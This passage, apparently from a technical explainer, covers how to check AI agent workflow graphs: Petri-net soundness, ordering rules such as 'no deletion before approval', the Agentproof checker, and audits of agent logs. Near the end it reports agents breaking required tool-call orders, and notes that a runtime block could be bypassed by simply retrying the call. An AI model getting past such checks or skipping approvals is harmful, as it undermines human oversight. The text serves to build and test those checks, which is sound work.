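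```python
def close_each(state):
    customers = state["customers"]
    if len(customers) > 20:
        raise ValueError("More than 20 accounts to close")
    return [Send("close_account", {"customer": c}) for c in customers]
```

Taking only the first 20 names would also stay within the cap, but it would delete 20 accounts based on a list that is probably wrong.

Airflow can also map a step over two lists, creating a copy for every combination. With 500 customers and three regional databases, that makes 1,500 deletions, although neither list has more than 1,024 items. Airflow's documentation describes the cap as a limit on the number of copies, but the failure it describes depends on the length of one returned list. A team that maps over two lists should test which limit applies.

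Another Airflow setting, max_active_tis_per_dag, limits how many copies run at once but not the total. With a limit of 16, the 500 one-minute deletions would take 32 minutes, and stopping the run after five minutes would save 420 accounts. Without any limit on parallel work, all 500 could be deleted after one minute.

A cap applies to one run, so 25 runs of 20 deletions each still erase 500 records. It also doesn't ensure that the 20 customers are the right ones. A person has to check the names, which is possible in pattern 14 because the list is complete before the first copy starts. The deletions must then use the approved list, since a second search might return more names. Pattern 15 has no complete list to approve, so the reviewer can only set a cap or approve each addition.

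Drawing every possibility is rarely practical. Van der Aalst and colleagues show a graph for running up to three copies of a step, with a separate branch for each possible number, so the step appears 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 times. With the same design for up to 500 customers, it would appear 125,250 times. A number written beside a single step is much easier to review.

### Graphs edited during a run

Branches, loops and fan-out are part of the graph from the start. Some systems also change the graph itself during a run. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from exploring a fixed graph and from creating a graph for one task. Xavier and colleagues give the examples of adding an agent to a team and changing the rules for moving between steps. They warn that a check's results may no longer hold unless a program also checks the changed graph. Their checks take less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000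 steps, so repeating them after every edit adds little delay.

Developers can also change a graph while a run waits for a person. LangChain notes that a resumed LangGraph run uses its saved data with the newest version of the graph. Suppose the run is waiting at approve when a developer adds a legal review between refund and approve. Every path through the new graph includes the legal review, so a check from the start of the graph would pass. But this run is already past that point and will never reach the review. A useful check must therefore start from the run's current step and account for the steps already completed.

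The saved data needs checking as well. If a developer renames a data field, existing runs lose its saved value. Suppose the workflow stores a manager's refusal in a field called "refused", and the routing function treats an empty field as consent. If a developer renames the field while the run is paused, the workflow could carry out the deletion that the manager refused.

Whether an edit is safe depends on what the arrows mean. An extra arrow from refund to delete changes nothing if arrows mean "waits for all", but if they mean "may go next", it opens a path that skips the manager. A program that lets added arrows through without a new review must therefore interpret arrows the same way the engine does.

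Xavier and colleagues mention the alternative of making workflow definitions immutable, so that nobody can edit the graph of a running job. A reviewer then knows that the approved graph is the one in use. But a correction can't reach jobs already under way. If a developer finds a fault in the delete step, somebody may have to cancel the waiting closures and restart them, even though some refunds have already gone out.

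A fixed graph also has to include every choice the agent may need. An ordinary agent loop can do this with two steps, one in which a model picks a tool and one that runs it, with an arrow in each direction between them. Such a graph never needs editing, but approving it lets the agent use any available tool in any order.

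## How can a workflow be proved always able to finish?

A search along the arrows can show that every step has a path to an exit. If the workflow has parallel branches, a run can still get stuck, because a step on that path may be waiting for output that another branch will never produce. The workflow can also reach its end while another branch is still running. Since the 1990s, business process researchers have been able to test for both faults with Petri nets, a type of diagram that Carl Adam Petri invented in the 1960s.

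### Petri nets and workflow nets

Van der Aalst (1997), in *Verification of Workflow Nets*, defines a Petri net as a triple (P, T, F), where P is a finite set of places, T is a finite set of transitions, and F ⊆ (P × T) ∪ (T × P) is a set of arrows. An arrow can lead only from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. Places hold tokens, and the distribution of tokens over the places is the net's state, or marking.

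A transition is enabled if every place with an arrow to the transition holds at least one token. An enabled transition may fire, which removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition has an arrow to.

In a Petri net model of a workflow, transitions are steps and places are conditions, such as "the data has been exported". To translate the account-closing graph, we put a place on every arrow, another before fetch and another after confirm.

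| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | start | ready to export, ready to refund |
| Export | ready to export | exported |
| Refund | ready to refund | refunded |
| Approve | refunded | approved |
| Delete | exported, approved | deleted |
| Confirm | deleted | end |

A run begins with one token in "start". Fetch turns it into two tokens, one for each branch, and delete needs one from each branch. The net can reach nine markings, one for each possible set of completed steps.

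In a Petri net, the two readings of an arrow look different. If a step has to wait for several others, arrows lead into it from several places. If a run has to choose between steps, arrows lead from one place to each of them, and only one step can take the token.

The account-closing net is also a workflow net. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place, which no arrow enters, and one end place, which no arrow leaves. Every other place and every transition must lie on a path from the start to the end.

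### The three conditions of soundness

A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions when a run begins with one token in the start place. Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues (2011), in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, call them:

- **Option to complete:** from every marking the run can reach, it can still reach the marking with one token in the end place and none anywhere else.
- **Proper completion:** whenever there is a token in the end place, all other places are empty.
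- **No dead transitions:** every step can fire in at least one run.

Let i be the marking with one token in the start place and o the marking with one token in the end place, and let M →* M′ mean that some series of steps leads from M to M′. The option to complete is ∀M (i →* M ⇒ M →* o), and proper completion is ∀M (i →* M ∧ M ≥ o ⇒ M = o).

The option to complete implies proper completion. Every step in a workflow net produces at least one token, and no step can take a token out of the end place. Leftover tokens can therefore move or reach the end place as extra tokens, but they can't all disappear. Checking proper completion separately is still useful, because the reviewer can see from a failure that work is left over.

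A DAG in which every step waits for all its predecessors is always sound if it has a single first step and a single last step. (If it doesn't, the designer can add empty ones.) In its Petri net, each place between two steps has exactly one arrow in and one arrow out, so no two steps compete for a token. At any point in a run, the earliest step in a topological order that hasn't fired has all the tokens it needs, because all its predecessors have finished. The run can therefore always continue until every step has fired once, and the only token left is then the one in the end place.

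For such a graph, a check for cycles is enough to prove soundness. The difficulties start when a workflow combines parallel work with choices.

### A refusal that leaves work behind

Suppose the manager can refuse to close the account. A new step, undo, then takes back the refund, erases the exported copy and ends the case. In *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (1998), van der Aalst represents a choice by a separate transition for each outcome, so the net gains two transitions, refuse and undo, and approve is unchanged.

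| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (as before) | refunded | approved |
| Refuse | refunded | refused |
| Undo | refused | end |

If the manager refuses, the undo task puts a token in "end", but the other branch still has a token in "ready to export" or "exported". Only the delete task could use up that token, and it can't run without an approval, so the net violates proper completion. The net can reach 13 markings, and from four of them it can no longer finish properly.

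This fault could leave personal data behind. If the export is slow, the undo step finds no copy to erase, and the case counts as closed. The export then finishes and saves a file of the customer's data that no later step will remove.

One way to repair the workflow is to make the decision wait for both the export and the refund. Approve and refuse then each take a token from "exported" and one from "refunded", so nothing else is running when the manager chooses. The repaired net is sound, but the manager gets the request at minute 8 instead of minute 5, and closing an account takes 20 minutes instead of 17.

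Another repair lets the manager decide as early as before but makes undo wait for the export. Undo then takes a token from "exported" as well as from "refused". An approved closure again takes 17 minutes, and listing the 11 markings the net can reach shows that the net is sound. However, delete and undo now share the input place "exported" but not their other input place. Van der Aalst recommends checking such designs twice, because they mix choice with parallel work and errors in them are easy to miss.

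### Joins that don't match their splits

Many unsound workflows split in one way and join in another. Van der Aalst's rule is that a join should match the split before it.

| How the branches begin | Join waits for every branch | Join continues at each arrival |
|---|---|---|
| All of them run in parallel | Correct | Later steps run more than once |
| The run chooses one of them | The run waits forever | Correct |

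Suppose the company wants to write to the customer whether the manager approves or refuses. A developer takes the version in which the decision waits for both branches, and draws arrows to confirm from both delete and undo. If confirm waits for all its predecessors, it needs a token from each, but every run contains only one of the two, so the workflow deadlocks. After an approval, the record is gone, the customer gets no letter and the case stays open. The backward search that Xavier and colleagues use on loops would miss this, because every step has a path to the exit. To fix it, the developer can have delete and undo put their tokens in the same place, from which confirm needs only one.

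The reverse mistake is to let delete start when either of its predecessors finishes. In the original net without a refusal, export and approve would then put their tokens in one shared place, and delete would need only one of them. Delete could start as soon as the export finished, as under Airflow's one_success rule. The manager's later approval would put a second token in the shared place, so delete and confirm would run again, and the run would end with two tokens in the end place.

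A soundness check would reject this net because of the extra token, not because the deletion comes before the approval. A developer could change the design so that only the first token to arrive starts the deletion, and the case closes after the second token arrives and a final step removes it. This version is sound, but it still deletes the record before the manager answers.

### The theorem behind the check

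A program can check a small net for soundness by listing all its markings. *Verification of Workflow Nets* also contains a theorem that links soundness to two standard properties of Petri nets, so existing analysis tools can check for it.

The theorem uses a short-circuited version of the net, with an extra transition t* that takes a token from the end place and puts one in the start place, so every finished case starts a new one. The workflow net is sound if and only if the short-circuited net is live and bounded. A net is live if every transition can still fire later, whatever has happened so far. It is bounded if there is a fixed limit on the number of tokens in any place.

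Liveness and boundedness together imply soundness. In a live net, t* can always fire again, so the run can always get a token to the end place. If some other tokens, X, were left over at that moment, firing t* would return the net to its starting position with X added. Repeating the same steps would leave 2X, then 3X, and so on without limit, which is impossible in a bounded net. So nothing can be left over, and the net meets the conditions on completion. It also has no dead transitions, because it is live.

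The other direction starts from a sound net. If the number of tokens could grow without limit, some run would pass through a marking M and later through M + X, the same marking with extra tokens X. From M, some series of steps leads to a single token in the end place. The same steps from M + X would leave X behind, contradicting proper completion. The net is therefore bounded, and adding t* doesn't change this because t* only restores the starting marking. The short-circuited net is also live. From any marking, the run can finish, start again through t* and reach any step, because no step is dead.

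The first version of the refusal branch fails this test because it is not bounded. Every refused closure leaves behind a token from the export, so the number of tokens can grow without limit.

Van der Aalst also uses the theorem to show that certain changes to a workflow always keep it sound. The designer can replace a step with:

- two steps in sequence
- a choice between two steps
- two parallel steps, with a fork before them and a join after them
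- a loop that repeats a step zero or more times

A workflow built from a single step using only these replacements is always sound. A planning program limited to them would never produce a workflow that leaves a branch unfinished or waits for an outcome that can't occur. But it couldn't produce every sound workflow. For example, it couldn't make the cheaper repair of the refusal branch.

### How hard is it to decide?

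The number of markings can grow very quickly. A workflow that starts 20 one-step branches in parallel has more than a million markings, because each branch may or may not have finished. In 1998, van der Aalst wrote that most workflows had fewer than 100 tasks and fewer than 200,000 states, and that standard tools could handle them.

A program can check many larger workflows without listing their markings. In a free-choice net, any two steps that share one input place share all of them. Whenever one of the steps can run, so can the other, so the choice between them never depends on how far another branch has got. The first repair of the refusal branch is free-choice because approve and refuse both need "exported" and "refunded". The other repair isn't, because delete needs "approved" and undo needs "refused". A program can decide whether a free-choice net is sound in polynomial time, meaning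 that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the net's size. Van der Aalst found that only a few workflow products of the 1990s let users draw nets that weren't free-choice.

The exact difficulty of deciding soundness for workflow nets in general remained open for about two decades. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022) that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that any method that works for all workflow nets needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net.

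Earlier papers had already described the problem as this hard, because testing for liveness and testing for boundedness are each hard. Blondin and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, since testing for both together can be easier than testing for either alone. In free-choice nets, testing for boundedness alone is EXPSPACE-complete and testing for liveness alone is coNP-complete, but testing for both together takes polynomial time.

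### Workflows that can cancel steps

Another way to repair the refusal branch is to have undo cancel the export. A Petri net can model this with a reset, which removes all tokens from chosen places when a transition fires. If undo empties "ready to export" and "exported", a refusal leaves no export tokens behind and doesn't have to wait for a slow export. The net can reach 11 markings, and it is sound.

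Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues proved in *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!* that no program can decide soundness correctly for every workflow net with resets, however much time and memory it has. This matters in practice because many workflow languages include some form of cancellation.

Despite this result, a program can still check a particular workflow with resets if its net has a finite number of markings, because it can list them all, as it can for the account-closing net. *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets* (Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a workflow net's ordinary arrows form no cycle, the number of tokens is limited even with resets. The limit is at most exponential in the size of the net and the number of tokens at the start. The paper leaves soundness for later work, but the limit means that a program can in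 principle list every marking and check it. A developer who wants both cancellation and a guaranteed answer can therefore avoid loops, or unroll them up to a fixed number of rounds.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Sometimes the three conditions are stricter than necessary. If an agent starts several searches and needs only the first good result, it may not matter that another search is still running when the case ends. In their survey, van der Aalst and colleagues compare the original definition, which they call classical soundness, with seven others. The table applies four of these to the first version of the refusal branch, in which the export's token is left over.

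| Version | What it requires | Does the workflow pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Every run can still finish properly, but there may be dead steps | No |
| Relaxed | Every step occurs in at least one run that finishes properly | No |
| Lazy | Every run can still put one token in the end place, and never more than one, but other tokens may remain | Yes |
| Easy | At least one run finishes properly | Yes |

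Lazy soundness would be a reasonable standard for the searches but not for the export, where leftover work may create a file of personal data. Relaxed soundness assumes that whoever makes the choices will avoid the bad runs. Van der Aalst and colleagues contrast it with "lunacy proof" versions of soundness, in which no choice can lead to a deadlock. A reviewer has good reason to want a lunacy-proof version when a language model makes the choices.

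The remaining three versions concern several cases running in the same net. A net is k-sound if a run that begins with k tokens in the start place can always end with k tokens in the end place and none elsewhere. Up-to-k-soundness requires this for every number of cases up to k, and generalised soundness requires it for every number. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt found that generalised soundness is PSPACE-complete, which makes it easier to decide than classical soundness.

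Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Soundness of reset workflow nets* that generalised soundness is undecidable too when a net has resets. They also found a procedure that always correctly reports either that a single case can finish or that the net fails for some number of cases. Its worst-case running time is far too long for immediate use.

A net can satisfy generalised soundness and still mix up different customers' cases. The original account-closing net is sound for any number of cases, but its tokens don't show which customer they belong to. If Anna's export and Ben's approval are both complete, their two tokens together enable delete. Van der Aalst describes preventing this by labelling each token with its case or by giving each case its own copy of the net.

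### Errors in industrial models

Designers who work without a checking tool often draw unsound workflows. The SAP reference model is a well-studied collection of 604 process models from the business software company SAP. According to the 2011 survey by van der Aalst and colleagues, a simple technique found obvious flaws such as deadlocks in at least 5.6% of them, and a more precise analysis later found errors in 20.9%. In another collection of more than 2,000 models from various sources, at least 10% had errors.

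Many errors in the SAP models came from mismatched splits and joins. Others came from combining two things in one diagram. For example, one model described both a vacant position and the applications for it. It was built for one application per position, so it deadlocked when several people applied.

These checks can be fast enough for an editor to run while somebody is still drawing the workflow. Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2009), in *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models*, tested 735 models from industry with three methods, including Woflan, a tool that van der Aalst's group developed for checking workflow nets. *Analysis on demand* (2011), a later version of the study on IBM Research's website, reports that a check takes a few milliseconds.

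A verdict of "unsound" is more useful if it also locates the fault. One way to find the fault is to shrink the net gradually using rules that preserve soundness, such as merging two consecutive steps. The correct parts collapse, and the mistake is often visible in what remains. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for BPMN, a widely used notation for business processes. The tool finds errors in under half a second, explains them and can suggest corrections.

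### What soundness ignores

A soundness check assumes that a workflow can take any branch at a choice, whatever the data. In *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management*, van der Aalst leaves out this data because nobody can fully model how a manager or customer will decide, and argues that a workflow that is sound without its data will also be sound with it. This holds only if the data always allows a suitable branch. Suppose the agent goes to delete if the manager's answer is "yes" and to undo if it is "no", and the manager writes "yes, but not before Friday". Neither condition is true, so the run stops even though the net shows two ways forward. A reviewer therefore has to check that the conditions cover every possible answer or that there is a default branch.

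Loops raise a similar problem, because soundness requires only that a run can always finish, not that it will. The letter loop can pass the check even if the scoring model rejects every version. Van der Aalst rules out such endless runs by assuming strong fairness, which means that a run cannot go on forever without taking a step that keeps becoming possible. This assumption was meant for choices by people and ordinary software, and a model that keeps rejecting letters for the same reason violates it. Van der Aalst notes that such behaviour is easy to detect by counting how often each step runs for a case.

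The net also leaves out time, so it treats approve as a step that can happen, whether the manager takes ten minutes or never replies. To handle a missing reply, the designer has to add a time-out as another outcome and check the new net. The analysis also covers only one case at a time, so it can't detect a deadlock in which two closures each hold a database lock that the other needs.

Soundness also doesn't depend on what the steps do. If we swap the names "refund" and "delete" in the original account-closing graph, the agent erases the record before the manager sees the request and pays the refund after the approval. The net has the same shape, so it is still sound. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) shows how to translate a sound net in which no place ever holds more than one token into an equivalent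 set of ordering rules. But those rules describe the order the designer drew, so somebody still has to state separately that no deletion may come before an approval.

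## Can ordering rules be checked before the workflow runs?

A sound workflow can still delete a customer's record before the manager has seen the request. To check that this can't happen, someone has to state the company's requirement as an ordering rule, such as "no deletion before approval". A program can then search all the runs the workflow allows for one that breaks the rule.

### Response and precedence

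Business process researchers often write such rules in Declare, a language made up of ready-made patterns called templates. According to Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, people working under such rules may do the work in any way that breaks none of them. Two templates concern the order of a pair of steps, a and b:

- Response: after a, b must follow at some point.
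- Precedence: b may not occur before a has occurred.

Their exact meaning comes from linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version for runs that end. In a run of n steps, the following hold at position i:

- F φ ("eventually"), if φ holds at some position from i to n
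- G φ ("always"), if φ holds at every position from i to n
- φ U ψ ("until"), if ψ holds at some position j from i to n, and φ holds at every position from i up to j − 1

Response is then G(a → F b). Precedence is (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b, which means b does not occur until a has occurred, or b never occurs.

"No deletion before approval" is a precedence rule. People can easily write it as a response rule by mistake, because "a deletion requires an approval" sounds like "if there is a deletion, there must be an approval".

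| Run | Precedence: no delete before approve | Response: after delete, approve must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch, export, refund, approve, delete, confirm | Kept | Broken |
| Fetch, delete, approve | Broken | Kept |
| Fetch, export, delete, confirm | Broken | Broken |
| Fetch, refund, and then the run stops | Kept | Kept |

The response rule rejects the correct run and accepts one in which the manager approves after the record has gone.

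Precedence also has a gap, because one approval covers every later deletion. A loop could erase 20 accounts after a single approval without breaking the rule. Barbaro and colleagues use a stricter template, alternate precedence, which would require a new approval before each deletion.

### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

To check a rule, a program first turns it into a small automaton, a machine that reads the steps of a run one by one and changes state. For "no deletion before approval", three states are enough. The automaton starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved" and a deletion moves it to "broken", and it never leaves either of these two states. The search then works as follows:

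1. Pair the workflow's starting state with "waiting".
2. From each pair, try every step that the workflow allows next, and update both halves.
3. If a pair contains "broken", report the steps that led to it.
4. If no new pairs turn up, report that no run can break the rule.

The account-closing graph has nine states, so there are at most 27 pairs. The search reaches only nine of them, and none contains "broken". Without the arrow from approve to delete, the search would find a run that breaks the rule: fetch, export, delete. If somebody swapped the names "refund" and "delete", which a soundness check can't detect, the search would find the rule broken after two steps.

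Response rules need one more test because a run can also break them by ending too early. For "after delete, confirm must follow", the program has to check whether any run can end with the automaton still in the state where a confirmation message is due. It will find a failed confirmation only if the workflow's states include failures.

If every step in a DAG runs once, a program can check a precedence rule without an automaton by following the arrows. Step a always runs before step b if and only if a chain of arrows leads from a to b. An automaton becomes useful when the workflow has choices or loops, or when the rule involves more than two steps. In general the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to De Giacomo and Vardi, so no known method is fast for every rule and workflow. But the rules that companies need for approvals are usually short.

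### Following one path at a time

The search above assumed that each task waits for all the tasks with arrows into it. A simpler program treats each path through the graph as a complete run, so it wrongly reports that fetch, export, delete breaks the rule.

A path search can also miss real violations. Suppose the company forbids copying a customer's data after the manager approves the closure. The graph allows the steps to run in the order fetch, refund, approve, export, which breaks this rule. But export and approve are on different branches, so no single path contains both.

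| Rule | Path search | Runs under the waits-for-all reading |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion before approval | Reports fetch, export, delete | None breaks the rule |
| No export after approval | Reports nothing | Fetch, refund, approve, export breaks the rule |

Missing a violation is the more serious fault, because nobody will look into it. To avoid both faults, the program has to search the sets of completed steps, or the markings of a Petri net, which can far outnumber the steps.

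### Agentproof

Agentproof, the checker that Xavier and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a path search. Its main practical advantage is that it reads the graph from the program's own objects, so developers don't have to redraw their workflow in a special modelling language. It can do this for four frameworks, which describe order in different ways. LangGraph lists the graph's arrows. CrewAI derives the order from a list of tasks and a setting, and AutoGen from which agent may speak after which. Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops.

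Agentproof found the right steps and arrows in all 27 small test programs, but it sometimes misclassified LangGraph steps that involve a person or wrongly marked others as involving one. It identifies these steps by words such as "human" in their names, so it would classify an approval step called "approve" as a model call and might classify "human_readable_summary" as a step involving a person.

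Six checks look only at the shape of the graph and the kinds of step:

- A run can reach every exit.
- Every step that a run can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every step except an exit has an arrow out.
- Every arrow out of a routing step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human step. (A stricter option requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.)
- Every tool step names its tools.

For ordering rules, Agentproof has a small language with seven forms.

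| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G !a` | a never occurs |
| `a -> F b` | After a, b must follow before a occurs again |
| `a U b` | a holds at every step until b occurs |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | After a, b must follow within k steps |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | After a, b and then c must follow before a occurs again |
| `(rule) AND (rule)` | Both rules hold |
| `(rule) OR (rule)` | At least one of the rules holds |

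Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects. In one, which sorts incoming email, the step that drafts replies to normal messages had no arrow to the step that sends them, so those replies would never go out. In another, a group of brainstorming agents had no path to the exit, so they would take turns forever. Ten workflows had no human step, though the researchers grant that some may not have needed one. The researchers put typical mistakes in on purpose, so the results show that the tool can find such defects but don't measure how common they are.

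They also wrote 15 ordering rules and produced ten random runs of each workflow. Searching the graph before the run found every violation that the random runs exposed. It also found a missing review of a drafted email, which the random runs did not reach. The main reason to search the graph instead of relying on tests is that it can find violations that tests miss.

Checking the graph's shape took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 steps. The paper gives no such timing for the ordering rules, and the search that checks them visited at most 24 pairs of a step and an automaton state in the experiments. The search should still be fast on large graphs, because the number of pairs can't exceed the number of steps times the number of states.

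The search treats every branch as possible (an over-approximation), so it can raise false alarms, and nobody has measured how many it raises in practice. Xavier and colleagues argue that the search can't miss a violation, because every run follows some path through the graph. Their argument holds only if a run does one thing at a time, but Agentproof's format includes arrows for parallel work.

### A rule that asks for approval too late

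One of the 15 rules is meant to stop anyone from releasing software without approval. It comes from the change-management controls in SOC 2, a widely used auditing standard, and reads `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. As written, it requires an approval after the deployment. The documentation of Xavier and colleagues' released package confirms this reading, giving "fetch must be followed by validate" as the meaning of a rule with the same form.

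A second problem is that the automaton printed in the paper reports a violation only if two deployments come before an approval, so it does not report a single deployment made before approval.

| Run | No deployment before approval | The rule as written | The printed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, deploy | Kept | Broken | No violation |
| Deploy, approve | Broken | Kept | No violation |
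| Deploy | Broken | Broken | No violation |
| Approve, deploy, deploy | Kept | Broken | Violation |

Such leniency makes sense during a run, when an approval might still come. Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, part of the documentation for a set of temporal logic tools, points out that a monitor can't detect that a promised event never arrives. A search of the graph avoids this problem because the graph shows where runs end. It could report any path that reaches an exit while the automaton is still waiting for such an event.

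The language cannot express the intended rule directly. The natural formula is "not deploy, until approve", but the grammar allows "not" only to ban a step altogether, and it has no operators that refer to the past. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these operators are missing and report that none of their rules needed them. The deployment rule, however, needed either those operators or a negated "until".

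A developer can get around this while the workflow is running by labelling every event except deployments "harmless" and writing `harmless U tool:approve`. The printed automaton for "until" also accepts runs in which the approval never comes, as precedence requires. But in the search before the run, as the paper describes it, steps carry only their tool names or their kind, so these labels aren't available.

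Of the checks made before the run, the stricter human-step check is closest to a precedence rule. But it accepts any person on the path, so an employee who corrects the spelling of the customer's name would count as much as the manager who approves the deletion.

Anyone who writes an ordering rule should test it on at least one run it must accept and one it must reject. The runs "approve, deploy" and "deploy" would have exposed both faults here. This also applies when a language model writes the rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The rate may differ for ordering rules written in temporal logic.

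### Business rules and how hard they are to check

Companies had to prove that their processes obey regulations long before they used agents. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) describes each rule by a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. The requirement must hold at least once between the trigger and the deadline for an achievement obligation, and throughout that period for a maintenance obligation.

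"No deletion before approval" is a maintenance obligation because the record must exist from the start of the run until the approval. "After deletion, the customer must get a message" is an achievement obligation. The deletion triggers it, and it must be met by the end of the run.

The results apply to processes that have no loops and whose splits and joins nest properly, like those in the account-closing graph. Such a process is fully compliant if every run keeps every rule. The difficulty of checking this depends on what the rules may mention:

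- If each part of a rule is a single fact, such as "approved", the check takes polynomial time, even for many conditional rules. The same three researchers gave a method for this in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020).
- If a part may combine facts, such as "approved, or a private account with no balance", the problem is coNP-complete, even for a single rule that applies throughout the run. No known method is fast for every such case.

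The proof of the second result reduces tautology testing, which is coNP-complete, to checking a rule on a process. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the values of its variables. For a formula with k variables, the process has k two-way choices, each of which makes one variable true or false, so its 2ᵏ runs cover every combination of values. All of the runs keep the rule "this formula always holds" exactly when the formula is a tautology.

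Finding one compliant run can be harder than checking that all runs comply. For a set of single-fact rules that apply throughout the run, checking all runs takes polynomial time, but deciding whether at least one run keeps every rule is NP-complete. This is because a program can check all runs against one rule at a time, while a single compliant run has to satisfy all the rules together. A reviewer checking that approval comes before every deletion therefore has an easier task than an agent looking for a permitted route through a badly designed process.

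### Turning a workflow into a list of rules

The translation by Barbaro and colleagues runs in the other direction, from a sound net to a list of rules. It needs only three templates and writes one rule for each place. The account-closing net has eight places, so it yields eight rules:

- Fetch occurs at most once.
- The run ends with confirm.
- Six alternate-precedence rules, one for each arrow, include "no delete without a new approve" and "no delete without a new export".

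Barbaro and colleagues prove that the net allows exactly the runs that follow all the rules. The translation took 12 milliseconds for a net with 200 transitions.

A reviewer could compare such a list with the company's requirements. If the arrow from approve to delete were missing, the list would also lack the rule that requires approval before deletion. But a requirement can hold without being listed as a separate rule. No rule in the list mentions both refund and delete, but the combination of "no approve without a new refund" and "no delete without a new approve" requires a refund before a delete.

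Separate rules also help explain what went wrong in past runs. Barbaro and colleagues used the records of 975 building permit cases from a Dutch municipality and a net that an algorithm had derived from those records. They turned the net into 129 rules, and 77 of them were broken in at least one case. Three cases broke a rule about which steps must come before setting the decision status. In these cases, officials had recorded that no permit was needed, which the rule didn't allow for. Because the net came from the records and not from the law, a broken rule could mean a fault in the net rather than a mistake by an official.

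### Checking the log after the run

Conformance checking compares recorded runs with a workflow or a set of rules. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes similar uses of agents' logs, such as diagnosing failures and detecting abnormal behaviour. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies conformance checking to agents' tool calls. Its rules can refer to the data in a call as well as the call's name, so a company could require each customer's approval to come before that customer's deletion. A plain Petri net can't express this rule because its tokens don't identify the customer.

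Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls in a set procedure. The agents worked in a loop, so no engine enforced the order. Of the six groups of rules, every model did worst on those about the overall sequence, with pass rates between 11% and 69%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks, so checking only its answers would have missed almost all of these violations.

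The tools in this test did simple arithmetic, and the rules for each task came from a single reference run, so some of the violations may have been harmless changes of order. The overall score is a weighted share of the rules that a run keeps, so it can be high even when the run breaks an important rule. With ten equally weighted rules, a run that broke only "no deletion before approval" would score 0.9.

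A program can also apply the rules during the run and block a call before it takes effect. This works for precedence rules, because the program can check for an approval before it allows a deletion. It doesn't work for response rules, because an unfinished run can still satisfy them. *MENTOR* (2026) handles those by requiring the agent to complete any outstanding required actions before it finishes.

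When Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls and warned the agent, average scores rose for five of the seven models. But their program let a blocked call through if the agent repeated it, so an agent could still make an unapproved deletion by trying again. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave four models their worst scores. Ending a run early can also leave the work half done, for example with a refund paid and the account still open.

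A workflow that passes a check before it runs still needs its logs checked, because the first check examines only a model of the workflow. The engine may start a step as soon as one of the preceding steps finishes, although the checker assumed it would wait for all of them. Someone may change the graph while the run is paused. An "approve" step may return "no" without stopping the deletion that follows it. In each case the first check was correct for the graph it examined, and only the log can show that an unapproved deletion took place.

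Checking the log can't replace the earlier check either. It covers only runs that have happened, and it finds a wrongful deletion only after the record is gone. It also depends on what the engine logs. If the log contains only start times, a run in which the agent deleted the record while still copying it looks the same as one in which the copy was complete. The log has to include finish times as well to distinguish the two.

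## Which dependencies does the graph leave out?

Finish times in a log show whether two steps overlapped, but not whether the overlap changed the result. Overlap can change the result when the steps use shared state, meaning files, databases or memory that several steps read or write. If one step can affect another through shared state and no chain of arrows orders them, the graph has an undeclared dependency.

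### Bernstein's conditions

Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, gave a test for whether two parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. The parts can be of any size, so the test also works for the steps of a task graph. Let R(P) be the set of everything step P reads and W(P) the set of everything it writes. Steps P and Q can safely overlap if:

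- W(P) ∩ R(Q) = ∅, so P writes nothing that Q reads
- R(P) ∩ W(Q) = ∅, so Q writes nothing that P reads
- W(P) ∩ W(Q) = ∅, so they write nothing in common

If the first two conditions hold, each step reads the same values whenever the other one runs, so it also writes the same results. If the third holds too, neither step overwrites the other's results. (A model call's output can vary even when its input doesn't, but the other step then has no influence on it.)

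Only pairs of steps without a fixed order need this test. The account-closing graph has two such pairs, export with refund and export with approve. Suppose the company records payments in a ledger and the exported copy includes the customer's ledger entries.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Customer's record, ledger | Exported file |
| Refund | Customer's record | Ledger |
| Approve | Refund amount | Manager's decision |

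Export and approve meet all three conditions. Export and refund don't, because refund writes to the ledger that export reads. Both start at minute 2. If export reads the ledger before the refund is recorded, the file shows a balance the company still owes the customer; otherwise, it shows the refund. Either way, no step fails, and the agent goes on to delete the record.

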